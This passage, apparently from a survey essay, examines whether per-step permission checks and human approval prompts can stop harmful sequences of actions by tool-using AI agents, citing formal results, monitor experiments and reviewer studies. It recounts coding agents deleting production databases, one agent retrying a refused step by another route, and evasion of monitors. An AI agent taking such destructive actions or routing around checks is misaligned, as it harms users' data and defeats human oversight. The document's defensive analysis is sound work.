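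Spera also found at least one joint prerequisite in 42.6% of 900 trajectories from two public collections of multi-tool tasks (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The share was 47.4% in ToolBench G3 and 36.5% in TaskBench DAG. TaskBench came with labelled dependencies, but for ToolBench Spera used an automatic rule to identify them. Two people labelled 50 of the ToolBench trajectories by hand and mostly agreed with each other. Spera acknowledges that the rule may still systematically overcount or undercount, and had not finished planned checks on two further collections.

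The 42.6% figure measures dependence, whether or not it could lead to harm. In Spera's example of booking a trip to Paris, finding the best combination of prices requires the traveller's profile, the flight results and the hotel results, a joint dependency nobody would want to forbid. The count did not use a list of forbidden outcomes, so it does not show how many trajectories could have ended badly. It suggests that joint dependencies are ordinary in work with several tools, so a designer cannot treat them all as warning signs.

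Spera also reports that a simple planning program committed an "AND-violation", as Spera calls it, on 38.2% of the trajectories with joint dependencies. This means the program tried to take a step before all of its prerequisites were ready, such as comparing prices without the hotel results. The figure is not a rate of harm, because a planning error of this kind need not break any policy.

### Accumulation

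Suppose a company lets a customer service agent issue refunds of up to $500 without approval. The agent issues 60 refunds of $450 each. Every refund is under the limit, but together they total $27,000.

Whether the company has forbidden this outcome depends on its other policies. After a product recall, 60 refunds may be right. But suppose the company also limits refunds to $5,000 a day. The total is $4,950 after the eleventh refund and $5,400 after the twelfth, so the twelfth breaks the daily limit though both are for the same amount. A rule based only on the amount of each refund must allow both or block both.

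The refunds do not depend on each other, unlike the steps in the invoice example. Spera's closure does not represent this case because it tracks only which capabilities an agent has, and issuing 60 refunds adds no new capability to the set. Someone would have to add "exceeding the daily limit" to the model as a separate capability and write a rule for when the agent acquires it.

Kurady and colleagues describe the same mechanism with a purchasing agent whose purchases are each small enough to be permitted but together exceed its daily limit. They cite a legal precedent, the US rules on "structuring", which prohibit splitting up transactions to avoid a reporting requirement. The comparison is useful because the offence lies in the series of transactions rather than in any one of them. It is imperfect because structuring involves intent to evade the rule, whereas an agent may exceed its limit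 without anyone intending it.

The quantity need not be money. In another of their examples, an insurer requires a more senior decision on any application with three or more material exceptions, meaning departures from its guidelines that matter to the decision. Software finds four exceptions, and later steps reassess them:

| Step | What it does | Exceptions left |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Extraction | Flags an expired certificate, an address mismatch, an unclassified loss and a doubtful floor area | 4 |
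| Normalisation | Decides that the two addresses are the same property | 3 |
| Reconciliation | Removes the loss as a duplicate of a known claim | 2 |
| Classification | Rates the floor area discrepancy as immaterial | 1 |

The application then goes through without referral. Each of the three reassessments alone would have left three exceptions, which is enough for a referral. Whichever reassessment comes second takes the count below three, so the step that appears to be at fault depends on the order.

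This example is less clear-cut than the refunds. If the addresses match and the loss is a duplicate, the application has fewer exceptions and the insurer may have no reason to refer it. Kurady and colleagues therefore distinguish correcting an error, which has one right answer, from making a judgement call that could reasonably have gone either way. Only a series of judgement calls can shift the decision away from the person who should make it. Sixty refunds exceed a daily limit whether or not each was justified, but in the insurer's case someone has to assess the individual decisions.

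Omissions can also accumulate, even when each summary is an acceptable condensed version of the one before it. Kurady and colleagues imagine an insurance application that passes through several summaries before an underwriter reads it. The original contains five facts that matter, including a large earlier loss marked "under investigation". One summary keeps the amount of the loss but drops those two words, and a later one drops the loss altogether. The underwriter sees only one of the five facts and approves an application that would have gone to further review with the full file.

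Kurady and colleagues constructed these examples to explain the mechanism and did not measure how often it occurs. The arithmetic in the purchasing and refund cases holds regardless, but estimating how often an agent would actually issue 60 unjustified refunds would require evidence from real agents.

### Changed circumstances

As a second example, suppose an agent maintains a customer database and has permission to convert it to a new format and to delete old backups when disk space runs low. The conversion cuts off part of every address, but the program reports success. The agent then deletes the backup, which was the last complete copy.

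Both permissions were reasonable when the company granted them. It could risk a faulty conversion because it had a backup, and it could delete the backup because it had the original. But each step could remove the safeguard that justified permitting the other. The damage from the conversion became permanent only once the backup was gone.

The deletion command is the same whether or not the original is intact. In the invoice example, the agent sent on something it had made earlier. Here the deletion uses nothing from the conversion, but the conversion changes the situation in which the deletion takes place. A check may not need a record of earlier steps, since inspecting the database just before the deletion could reveal the damage. Spera's model doesn't cover this case either, because in it the agent never loses a capability once it has it, while here the agent loses the ability to restore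 the data.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online community for data professionals, lost a database in a similar way. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he describes using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a record, called the state, of what it manages. Grigorev had moved to a new laptop without that record, so Terraform began to duplicate existing infrastructure. He stopped it and asked the agent to remove the duplicates.

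While the agent was deleting the duplicates one by one, Grigorev copied over an archive containing the old state. He did not notice when the agent unpacked it into the folder it was working in. The agent then suggested running `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the current state, and he agreed. The command would have applied to the duplicates before the archive was unpacked, but now it applied to the live website and deleted the database and its automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the site, restored the data from a copy it had kept.

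The case shows the mechanism but is not a clean test of permission rules, because Grigorev had switched off the agent's permission checks. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he later wrote that letting the agent make and carry out changes from start to finish had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion. However, he knew about the command in advance and thought it sensible. He might well have approved a prompt showing only `terraform destroy`, because he expected that command and the prompt would not have shown that the state behind it differed from what he expected.

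A step can also become harmful because an earlier one failed. The AI Incident Database describes a report about Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, which allegedly continued as if a folder existed when it did not and moved a series of files there, overwriting all but one of them. If the destination folder is missing, a move command may rename the file to the folder's name, so each new file replaces the last. The commands would have been harmless if the folder had existed.

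Computer security has a related concept, the gap between "time of check" and "time of use". *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies it to agents that read something in one step and rely on it in a later one. For example, an agent might find a free slot in a calendar and then book it. If an attacker or another program changes the calendar in between, the agent acts on outdated information. In the backup and Terraform cases, the agent's own work caused the change, so shutting out attackers and other programs would not have prevented it.

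The check can also come too early. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurer that must refer any account with more than $250,000 in recent losses to a manager. The software finds $210,000 and correctly decides not to refer the account. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, which brings the total to $285,000, but no step checks the new total against the limit.

### One harmful step in a long run

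In April 2026 a coding agent used a call named `volumeDelete` to delete the production database of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the backups disappeared too. The hosting company explained that the call took effect immediately at the time and could not be undone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The hosting company later recovered the data and changed how the call works.

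The destructive call would have done the same damage if it had been the first step of the session. A rule that denied it, or a person who understood it and refused, would have prevented the loss. A longer run is more likely to contain at least one such step, but this alone does not mean that the sequence caused the harm.

Kurady and colleagues propose telling the two apart by checking whether every step complies with the rules that apply to it. If one does not, the case is an ordinary violation that a check on single steps could catch, even in the middle of a complicated process. For their example of the insurer's exceptions, they also require that no single reassessment would have changed the decision by itself.

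The test depends on how much the rules for single steps already cover. Some companies would never let an agent run `terraform destroy`, and under that rule Grigorev's loss would count as a local violation. But it would also have blocked the command when it applied only to the duplicates he wanted to remove. Likewise, a ban on all attachments would have protected the invoice rows but stopped the agent from sending the auditor a file with the correct totals.

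## Can a check at each step stop a harmful sequence?

A check at each step can stop a harmful sequence if it has enough information when the agent proposes the step that completes the harm. In the invoice example, the harness could have blocked the message to the auditor if it had a record that `report.csv` contained raw invoice rows. A stateless check lacks that information because it uses only the proposed call and its arguments, while a stateful check also uses what happened earlier in the trajectory. Both decide on one step at a time, so an organisation can use a stateful check and keep per-step permission.

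### A check with two states

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Fred Schneider, 2000) described stateful checks as "security automata". An automaton has a set of states and rules for moving between them. Before each step of a program, a monitor looks for a rule that covers the step in the current state. If it finds one, the step goes ahead and the state may change; otherwise, the monitor halts the program.

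Schneider's first example forbids a program to send messages once it has read a file. It needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the second has no rule for sending. This policy would not suit the invoice task, because the agent has to read the invoices to calculate the totals. A better automaton for the task records whether `report.csv` contains raw rows:

| Current state | Agent replaces the contents with totals | Agent copies raw rows into the file | Agent sends the file to the auditor |
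| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| No raw rows | No change | Change to "raw rows" | Allow |
| Raw rows | Change to "no raw rows" | No change | Deny |

Suppose the agent writes the totals to `report.csv` in one run and copies the raw rows into it in another. In both runs, it then proposes the same call to send the file to the auditor. The automaton allows the call in the first run and denies it in the second.

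A stateless check is an automaton with only one state, so it cannot record what the agent put in the file. Because the two calls have the same tool, file name and recipient, the check must allow both or deny both, however its rule is worded. The auditor therefore either receives the raw rows or never receives the totals. A check that opened the file could distinguish the two runs, but it would be using more than the call and its arguments.

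The refund example needs a different state, the total refunded so far that day. The check can then deny a refund that would exceed the daily limit. For the deleted backup, the state could be whether another complete copy of the data exists. Someone has to decide beforehand which of these the harness will record.

The harness also has to recognise the relevant events. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep in the system, and that the policy has to cover them all. A coding agent could copy the invoice rows with a file-editing tool, a shell command or a script it has just written. If the harness misses one, the automaton stays in the wrong state and allows the message.

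### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's main result concerns every mechanism that watches a program's steps and halts it before a breach. Such a monitor knows what the program has done so far, but not what it will do next or what it would have done in other circumstances. A policy that it can enforce must therefore meet three conditions:

1. The policy judges each run separately, without comparing it with other possible runs.
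2. Once a partial run has broken the policy, no later step can put it right.
3. Any run that breaks the policy does so within a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call policies of this kind safety properties, meaning roughly that a specified bad thing never happens. "Never send the auditor raw rows" is one, but "Send the auditor the totals eventually" is not, because however long the agent has delayed, it could still send them later. Adding a deadline of 50 steps would turn the second policy into a safety property, but a monitor that can only halt the agent still could not make it send the totals.

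This result is fairly encouraging for per-step permission. The leaked rows, the excessive refunds and the lost backup can all be detected from a finite history, so a stateful check could in principle stop each of them. A harness usually rejects a call and lets the agent continue instead of halting it, but according to Schneider, that option does not change which policies a monitor can enforce.

A monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties, because it does not control everything they depend on. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. Stopping the program does not stop time from passing. Similarly, a harness can refuse an agent's next call but cannot recall an email or necessarily stop a job already running on another company's server. Enforcement also requires that the program be unable to change the monitor's state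 or hide steps from it. An agent that can edit the harness's records does not meet this condition.

A monitor can enforce a stricter policy than the one its owner wants. This prevents every breach of the original policy, but it can also block acceptable runs, and the strictest possible policy permits nothing. When several monitors work together, the program must satisfy all their policies. This is consistent with Spera's theorem that two safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe together, because combining capabilities adds possible runs, while adding a monitor removes them.

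### Checking the permissions in advance

A company might prefer to show before the agent starts that no permitted sequence can cause a breach. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied a similar problem in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They represented permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use, such as a file. Each cell lists rights, such as the right to read. A fixed set of commands can change the table, for example by letting a file's owner give someone else the right to read it.

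A command leaks a right if it adds that right to a cell that did not already contain it. The starting table is safe for the right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Leaks are not necessarily bad, since people need them to share files. To find out whether a right could reach the wrong people, the owner removes trusted users from the table and asks whether the remaining users could spread it.

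Harrison and colleagues thought users should at least be able to tell whether giving away a right could let it spread to unauthorised people. But they proved that this question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. A programmer who answers an approval prompt by saving a permanent rule needs to know something similar.

Their proof uses a table of rights to imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each square of the tape becomes a row in the table. The rights record the symbols, the machine's current state and its position. Each command carries out one of the machine's moves, and one right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict for every machine whether it will reach that state, so no algorithm can predict every leak.

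The question is decidable in some restricted systems. If each command makes only one basic change, the shortest sequence that ends in a leak has a maximum length, so a program can try every sequence up to that length. Harrison and colleagues considered such systems unrealistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the 1976 proof of how hard this restricted case is, but the undecidability theorem does not depend on that proof. The question is also decidable if no command can create users or files, though the computation probably takes exponential time in the worst case.

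Other restrictions make the problem much easier. The textbook's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* cites a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year, which can be checked in time proportional to its size. Spera's model is also easy to check. It has a fixed list of capabilities and the agent never loses one, so the closure calculation finishes in at most as many rounds as there are capabilities. A company could use this calculation to check a fixed set of tools if it had listed all the relevant ways they combine. An agent that can create accounts, start other agents and pass on permissions is closer to the general case.

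Harrison and colleagues did not want their theorem to discourage people who verify operating systems. The theorem only means that these people have to work on individual systems or restricted classes of systems. It is also less of an obstacle for a monitor that runs alongside the agent, because the monitor only has to recognise when the next step would complete a leak, not predict whether any future sequence could cause one.

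### Policies that compare several runs

Some policies fail Schneider's first condition because judging one run requires knowing about other possible runs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. If it outputs 1, the record of that run does not show whether the output depended on the secret. An investigator would also need to know what the system could have produced with a different secret.

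The same problem could arise with an office agent that has access to a confidential list of planned redundancies. Suppose the list must not affect what the agent tells staff, and the agent tells an employee that a training course is full. The message looks ordinary whether or not the employee is on the list. To find out whether the list affected the message, an investigator would have to compare this run with one in which only the list was different.

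Clarkson and Schneider called policies on sets of runs hyperproperties. All the information-flow policies they investigated required comparing runs. A simpler rule, such as one that forbids a system from writing to the network after it reads a file, doesn't require this because a single run is enough to show a breach.

A monitor can still prevent forbidden flows by enforcing a stricter rule, such as barring the office agent from sending staff any messages once it has read the redundancy list. The list could then no longer influence any messages, but the rule would also block harmless ones. Pandey and colleagues described this choice between missed violations and false alarms for checks limited to a single run.

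Testing is another way to look for these flows. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, reviews methods for specifying and checking such policies, including methods for monitoring. A tester could run the office agent repeatedly with different redundancy lists and compare its messages. But the messages also vary by chance from run to run, so one pair of runs would prove little.

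### Refusing a step while there is still a way out

Stopping a program just before a breach doesn't help if the breach is already unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake well before the edge. The paper describes a "shield" for programs that learn by trial and error. The shield permits an action only if the program could still avoid every forbidden state afterwards, whatever happens around it.

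They illustrated the method with a water tank that holds 100 litres and must not overflow. An open valve lets in up to two litres a second, and once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. Opening it at 94 litres breaks no rule at that moment. But if nobody draws any water, six more litres could flow in before the valve can close, and the tank would reach its limit. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

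Alshiekh and colleagues build the shield by treating the task as a game between the program and its environment. They calculate the winning region, the set of all states from which the program can avoid a breach indefinitely. The whole game for the tank has 602 states. The shield allows every action that is certain to keep the program in the winning region and blocks the rest. They prove that no shield could block less and still guarantee safety in every environment that fits the model.

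Even so, the shield sometimes blocks an action that would have turned out well, because someone might have drawn water from the tank in time. *Follow the STARs* (2025) defines shields more narrowly, as mechanisms that intervene only if the program would surely violate its specification.

A shield could help with the database in the earlier example. It would block deletion of the backup unless another complete copy existed, and could block the conversion if there was no backup to return to. The difficulty is modelling the environment. Engineers know how fast water can enter a tank, but an agent deals with websites, other programs and people. If one of them behaves in a way the model excludes, the guarantee no longer applies. A more cautious model allows for more kinds of behaviour, but makes the shield block more harmless steps.

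### Tracking where a file came from

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor for cases like the invoices. It records the calls the agent actually makes and their effects, and does not rely on the agent's own description. It also keeps the lineage of each file, meaning the data from which the agent produced it. If L(*z*) is the set of sources recorded for a file *z*, and the agent writes a new file *z*′ from inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the rule is:

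L(*z*′) ⊇ L(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ L(*z*ₖ)

The new file therefore keeps all the sources of its inputs, even if the agent copied nothing from some of them. When the agent proposes to send `report.csv`, the monitor can trace the file back to the raw invoice rows.

A rule against sending anything derived from the raw rows would block both versions of the file, because the legitimate totals also come from those rows. Hossain and colleagues' monitor instead applies "summary totals only" to how the agent derived the file, so it has to track what the agent did with the rows as well as which rows it used.

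Before a consequential step, the monitor returns "unknown" if its records of the relevant files are incomplete, "violation" if the step's expected effect would break the user's policy, and "allowed" otherwise. In the main test, the harness blocked steps marked "unknown" or "violation".

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 24 pairs of tasks involving email, documents and purchasing. Each pair had a malicious and a harmless version. Two small language models ran each version five times. Without the monitor, the first model carried out a forbidden action in 52 of 120 malicious runs (43.3%). With the monitor blocking steps, it did so in 6 (5.0%). For the second model, the number fell from 58 to 7. With the monitor, each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

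In a separate test with scripted steps, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It detected 38 of the 40 local violations and 69 of the 80 cumulative ones. It also raised five false alerts on 120 harmless steps. Hossain and colleagues then removed parts of the monitor to see which ones mattered. The table gives the results for the first model.

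| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations detected, of 80 | False alerts, of 120 | Runs with a forbidden action, of 120 |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Complete | 69 | 5 | 6 |
| No links between files and their sources | 48 | 6 | 18 |
| No cumulative state | 16 | 3 | 31 |
| No comparison with the user's policy | 30 | 15 | 27 |
| Complete, but with some events unrecorded | 51 | 8 | 8 |

Removing the cumulative state hurt the monitor's performance most, as the two-state example suggests. The user's policy also mattered, because the monitor cannot tell what this user has forbidden from a general sense of which actions are risky. When some events went unrecorded, the monitor still prevented most forbidden actions, partly by blocking unknowns, but the model completed only 76.7% of its harmless runs.

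These results show that a check at each step can catch many cumulative violations with modest drawbacks, but they do not give a success rate for real companies. The 120 scripted violations were variations on only 24 tasks, and a strategy designed to get around the monitor reduced detection of cumulative violations to 60 of 80. Hossain and colleagues also tested how people who had to approve the steps themselves responded to the monitor's evidence.

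### Policies written for each task

A general-purpose agent needs different rules for different requests, and few users would write an automaton for each one. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Google in which a language model writes the policy. The model receives only the user's request and the tool documentation, so a malicious email or web page that the agent reads later cannot change the policy. The software converts the policy to an automaton and checks every proposed tool call against it.

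One of their examples is the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". A list of permitted tools would have to include reading transactions and sending money, which would let the agent send any amount to anyone. Nobody can fix the recipient in advance, because the agent has to look them up. Sapien's policy can require the agent to read the transactions first, and then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount listed there. If the policy contains only one payment step, the agent cannot repeat the payment.

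Sometimes the necessary steps are not known at the start, as when a user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. Sapien then leaves a gap in the policy and fills it once the agent has fetched the list. For conditions that ordinary code cannot check, such as whether an email accurately summarises a document, the policy can use another language model to answer a narrow yes-or-no question.

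Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checking whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a set of mostly short tasks, Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks, compared with 83–87% for lists of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, they ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks, compared with 32.4% for the lists. Most of the Toolathlon attacks used tools that the task needed, so a list of permitted tools could not block them.

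This comparison overstates what memory alone contributes. The lists put no limits on a call's arguments, so some of Sapien's advantage may come from rules such as "send email only to Alice", which a stateless check could also enforce. Comparing Sapien with a stateless system that also checked arguments would separate the effect of memory from the effect of such rules.

Agents completed almost as many tasks with Sapien as without any policy. On AgentDojo, they completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks, depending on the model. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548, mainly because writing the policy took time.

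Sapien does not correct a vague request. If a user says "handle my inbox", the policy has to be broad and may permit harmful steps. Tiffany and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent under an attacker's control could leak information through the timing or order of permitted calls. Clarkson and Schneider described this kind of flow, in which no single call has to look suspicious.

### How many rules need the history?

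Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tried to find out how much a record of earlier steps helps in practice. They wrote rules in a formal language that can refer to past events, and applied them to recordings of agents from existing security tests. They divided policies into four classes:

| Class | What the check needs | Example of a rule |
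| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Action-local | The current call | No transfers above a fixed amount |
| Relational | Data from earlier steps | No transfers to a payee missing from the account records |
| Metric | Earlier steps and their times | No export of data without consent in the past 24 hours |
| Content-semantic | The meaning of a text | No emails that give dangerous advice |

They began with five general rules, which required earlier approval before an agent deleted something, switched off a protection, made a payment, sent data out or changed a device's settings. Checking for earlier approval means looking at past steps, but the AgentDojo recordings contained no approvals, and only 6 of the 483 attacks in a second collection, STAC, contained one. On these recordings, all five rules therefore needed only the current call. The rules flagged almost every risky type of action, and a list of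 keywords would have given the same results.

The five rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on one model. They also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, which Kekatos and colleagues considered too many for automatic blocking. Agents' histories may still matter, because AgentDojo gives the agent a single request and no further contact with the user, so nobody can approve anything. In τ-bench, a test where the user and agent converse, users gave permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 recordings.

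Two more specific rules did need data from earlier steps. In one pair of banking runs, the agent read the inbox, looked up past transactions and sent money. The payee in the harmless run was a supplier from the transaction records, whereas the payee in the attack appeared only in an email. A rule that flagged only payees missing from the records reduced false alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for email recipients reduced false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9%.

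A check that relies on history also needs a way to tell which parts of the history to trust. The first version of the payee rule accepted names from any text laid out like an account record, including text an outsider could have written. Kekatos and colleagues changed it to accept a name only from the answer to a lookup the agent had actually made. This stopped every attempt in their tests to pass off a false payee as a known one, without reducing detection or causing more false alarms. The change would not help if an attacker controlled the account system.

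The researchers tested the metric rules only on logs they had written, because none of the recorded attacks included times. The whole study also used recordings, so it does not show how an agent would respond after a check blocked a step. The agent might find a harmless alternative or another route to the same harm.

Even a complete record of calls is not enough to decide the content-semantic cases, which depend on what a text means. These made up about 29% of the STAC attacks. Of the attacks that Sapien's policies failed to rule out, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on a question of meaning, usually about something the agent had written. A harness can refer these questions to a person or to another language model, though an attacker may be able to mislead the model.

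## Do human reviewers catch harmful steps and harmful sequences?

A harness can ask a person to approve a step when it cannot determine whether the step is acceptable. This helps only if the person refuses the steps that should not run. Several recent studies measured how often people refuse such steps, mostly using steps that are harmful in themselves. Hossain and colleagues also tested steps that are harmful only because of the agent's earlier actions.

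### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

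The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier in auto mode blocked 937 of the same set (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers in the table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
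| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the classifier, together they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. The testers would have caught only six that the classifier missed.

Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed the same.

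Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they had no code of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic does not mention randomizing the position of the dangerous command, so part of the decline could come from differences between testers who saw few prompts and those who saw many. The study also counted only commands that a reviewer should block. A reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%, because the comparison did not measure how much harmless work each reviewer would have stopped.

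Even with these reservations, 13.6% is very low for a command whose danger was visible in the prompt. The command was a local violation, which is easier to see than a cumulative one. The study therefore doesn't measure how often people catch cumulative violations, but it gives little reason to expect that people clicking through prompts would notice them.

Some dangerous commands look harmless. Willison (2026) gave the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a program that downloads model files before it runs the tests. The program steals data, but an approval prompt would show an ordinary set-up command. Willison accepted that asking people to approve every few steps does not produce safe behaviour, but doubted that auto mode could catch this command either.

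### A short session with many violations

People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions, including reading the user's bank transactions and buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

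Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. One of the seven overreaching actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of 34 participants approved. Excluding that call, participants blocked about 68% of the overreaching actions.

Yan's sessions took about 11 minutes and more than a third of the actions were violations, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among routine ones. The prompts in Yan's study also described each action in everyday language. Because the participants and actions also differed, the two studies cannot show which of these conditions matters most. Real coding sessions are closer to Anthropic's in length and in how rarely violations appear.

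For a second group in Yan's study, a model let eight of the 18 actions run and sent the other ten, including all seven violations, to the participant. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, so cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 brought no visible improvement. With so few prompts, fatigue may not have set in for either group.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they put off most decisions until an action came up. They then approved 133 of the 199 violations that reached them, or 67%, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Yan is cautious about this comparison because the participants' own rules determined which prompts they saw. Still, it does not support the idea that people who have thought about their limits beforehand will enforce them when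 prompted.

### What users approve in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. In March, the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported a figure of 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts off, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows every command beginning with `python` allows nearly any action, because the agent can write a Python program to carry it out.

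OpenAI found the same kind of rule among its own staff. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a sizeable minority allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file permanently allowed Codex to start another copy of Codex with its restrictions off. They blame frustration with constant interruptions, and add that users also approve commands they do not fully understand, because of fatigue, lack of expertise or both.

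A 97% approval rate alone does not show that reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. It does not show that users trust the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users grant more autonomy. Experienced users may have learned that the agent is reliable, or they may have grown tired of checking. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only if they know which commands were harmful, as they did in the tester study.

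Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm (comparable to deleting rows from a production database) that the user had not explicitly requested. Users had chosen their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, and the rates across all sessions could be very different.

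Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. People may review better when they see the whole task instead of one step, but other differences between plans and prompts could also explain the gap. Rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a revision, and a user may reject a harmless plan because it is too ambitious or uses the wrong library, so the 39% does not measure how many harmful plans people catch. A plan also arrives before the work starts, when the user is thinking about what to do, while a permission prompt interrupts work already under way.

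People can also take an active part in a decision and still follow the agent. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with a coding agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The participants, who did not know this, chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Following the agent was not a mistake here, but a user who rejects one plan and accepts the next may still have let the agent decide most of what the plan contains.

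### The arithmetic of long runs

A small risk at each step becomes a large one over a long run. Suppose that each step has a probability *p* of being harmful in itself, that the steps are independent, and that a reviewer blocks a share *r* of the harmful ones. The probability that at least one harmful step gets through in *n* steps is:

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

The table uses one harmful step in 1,000 as an illustration, with the two rates from the tester study.

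| Steps in the run | No review | Review that blocks 13.6% | Review that blocks 89% |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 50 | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 39% | 35% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 82% | 20% |

At 500 steps, a reviewer as attentive as the average tester lowers the risk only from 39% to 35%. A reviewer who performs throughout as the testers did after 50 prompts lowers it only to 38%. Even the better reviewer lets a harmful step through in one in five runs of 2,000 steps, so a good rate per step does not guarantee a safe run.

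The figure of one in 1,000 is not a measurement. For comparison, Trębacz and colleagues report that an automated reviewer denied seven of 10,000 Codex actions, or about one in 1,400, in an illustrative snapshot at OpenAI. Some of the denied actions may have been harmless, and the reviewer may have missed harmful ones.

The assumption that harmful steps are independent is also doubtful. An agent that has misunderstood its task may propose several harmful steps in a row and none in other runs. For the same average rate, this clustering makes fewer runs harmful but puts more harm in each. The formula also assumes that an agent will not try again after a refusal, but it can. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests. The agent then continued with another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the intended limit. If an agent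 attempts the same harmful step three times and the reviews are independent, a reviewer who blocks 89% of harmful steps stops all three attempts about 70% of the time. A reviewer who blocks 13.6% stops all three about 0.3% of the time.

This arithmetic does not measure cumulative harm. In the earlier refund example, no single refund is harmful, so *p* is zero and the formula gives zero risk for a run of any length. Estimating the risk of a harmful total requires knowing how often permitted steps combine to cause harm, which cannot be calculated from the rate at which single steps are harmful.

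### Showing reviewers what happened earlier

Hossain and colleagues tested whether reviewers make better decisions when they can see more of the trajectory. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval interfaces. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests from an agent, six harmless and six that broke the user's instructions, for 960 decisions in total. The tasks involved email, documents and purchasing, and took up to 12 steps.

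| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved, of 120 | Harmless requests approved, of 120 | Median time per decision |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| A short description of the action | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool, file and recipient as well | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
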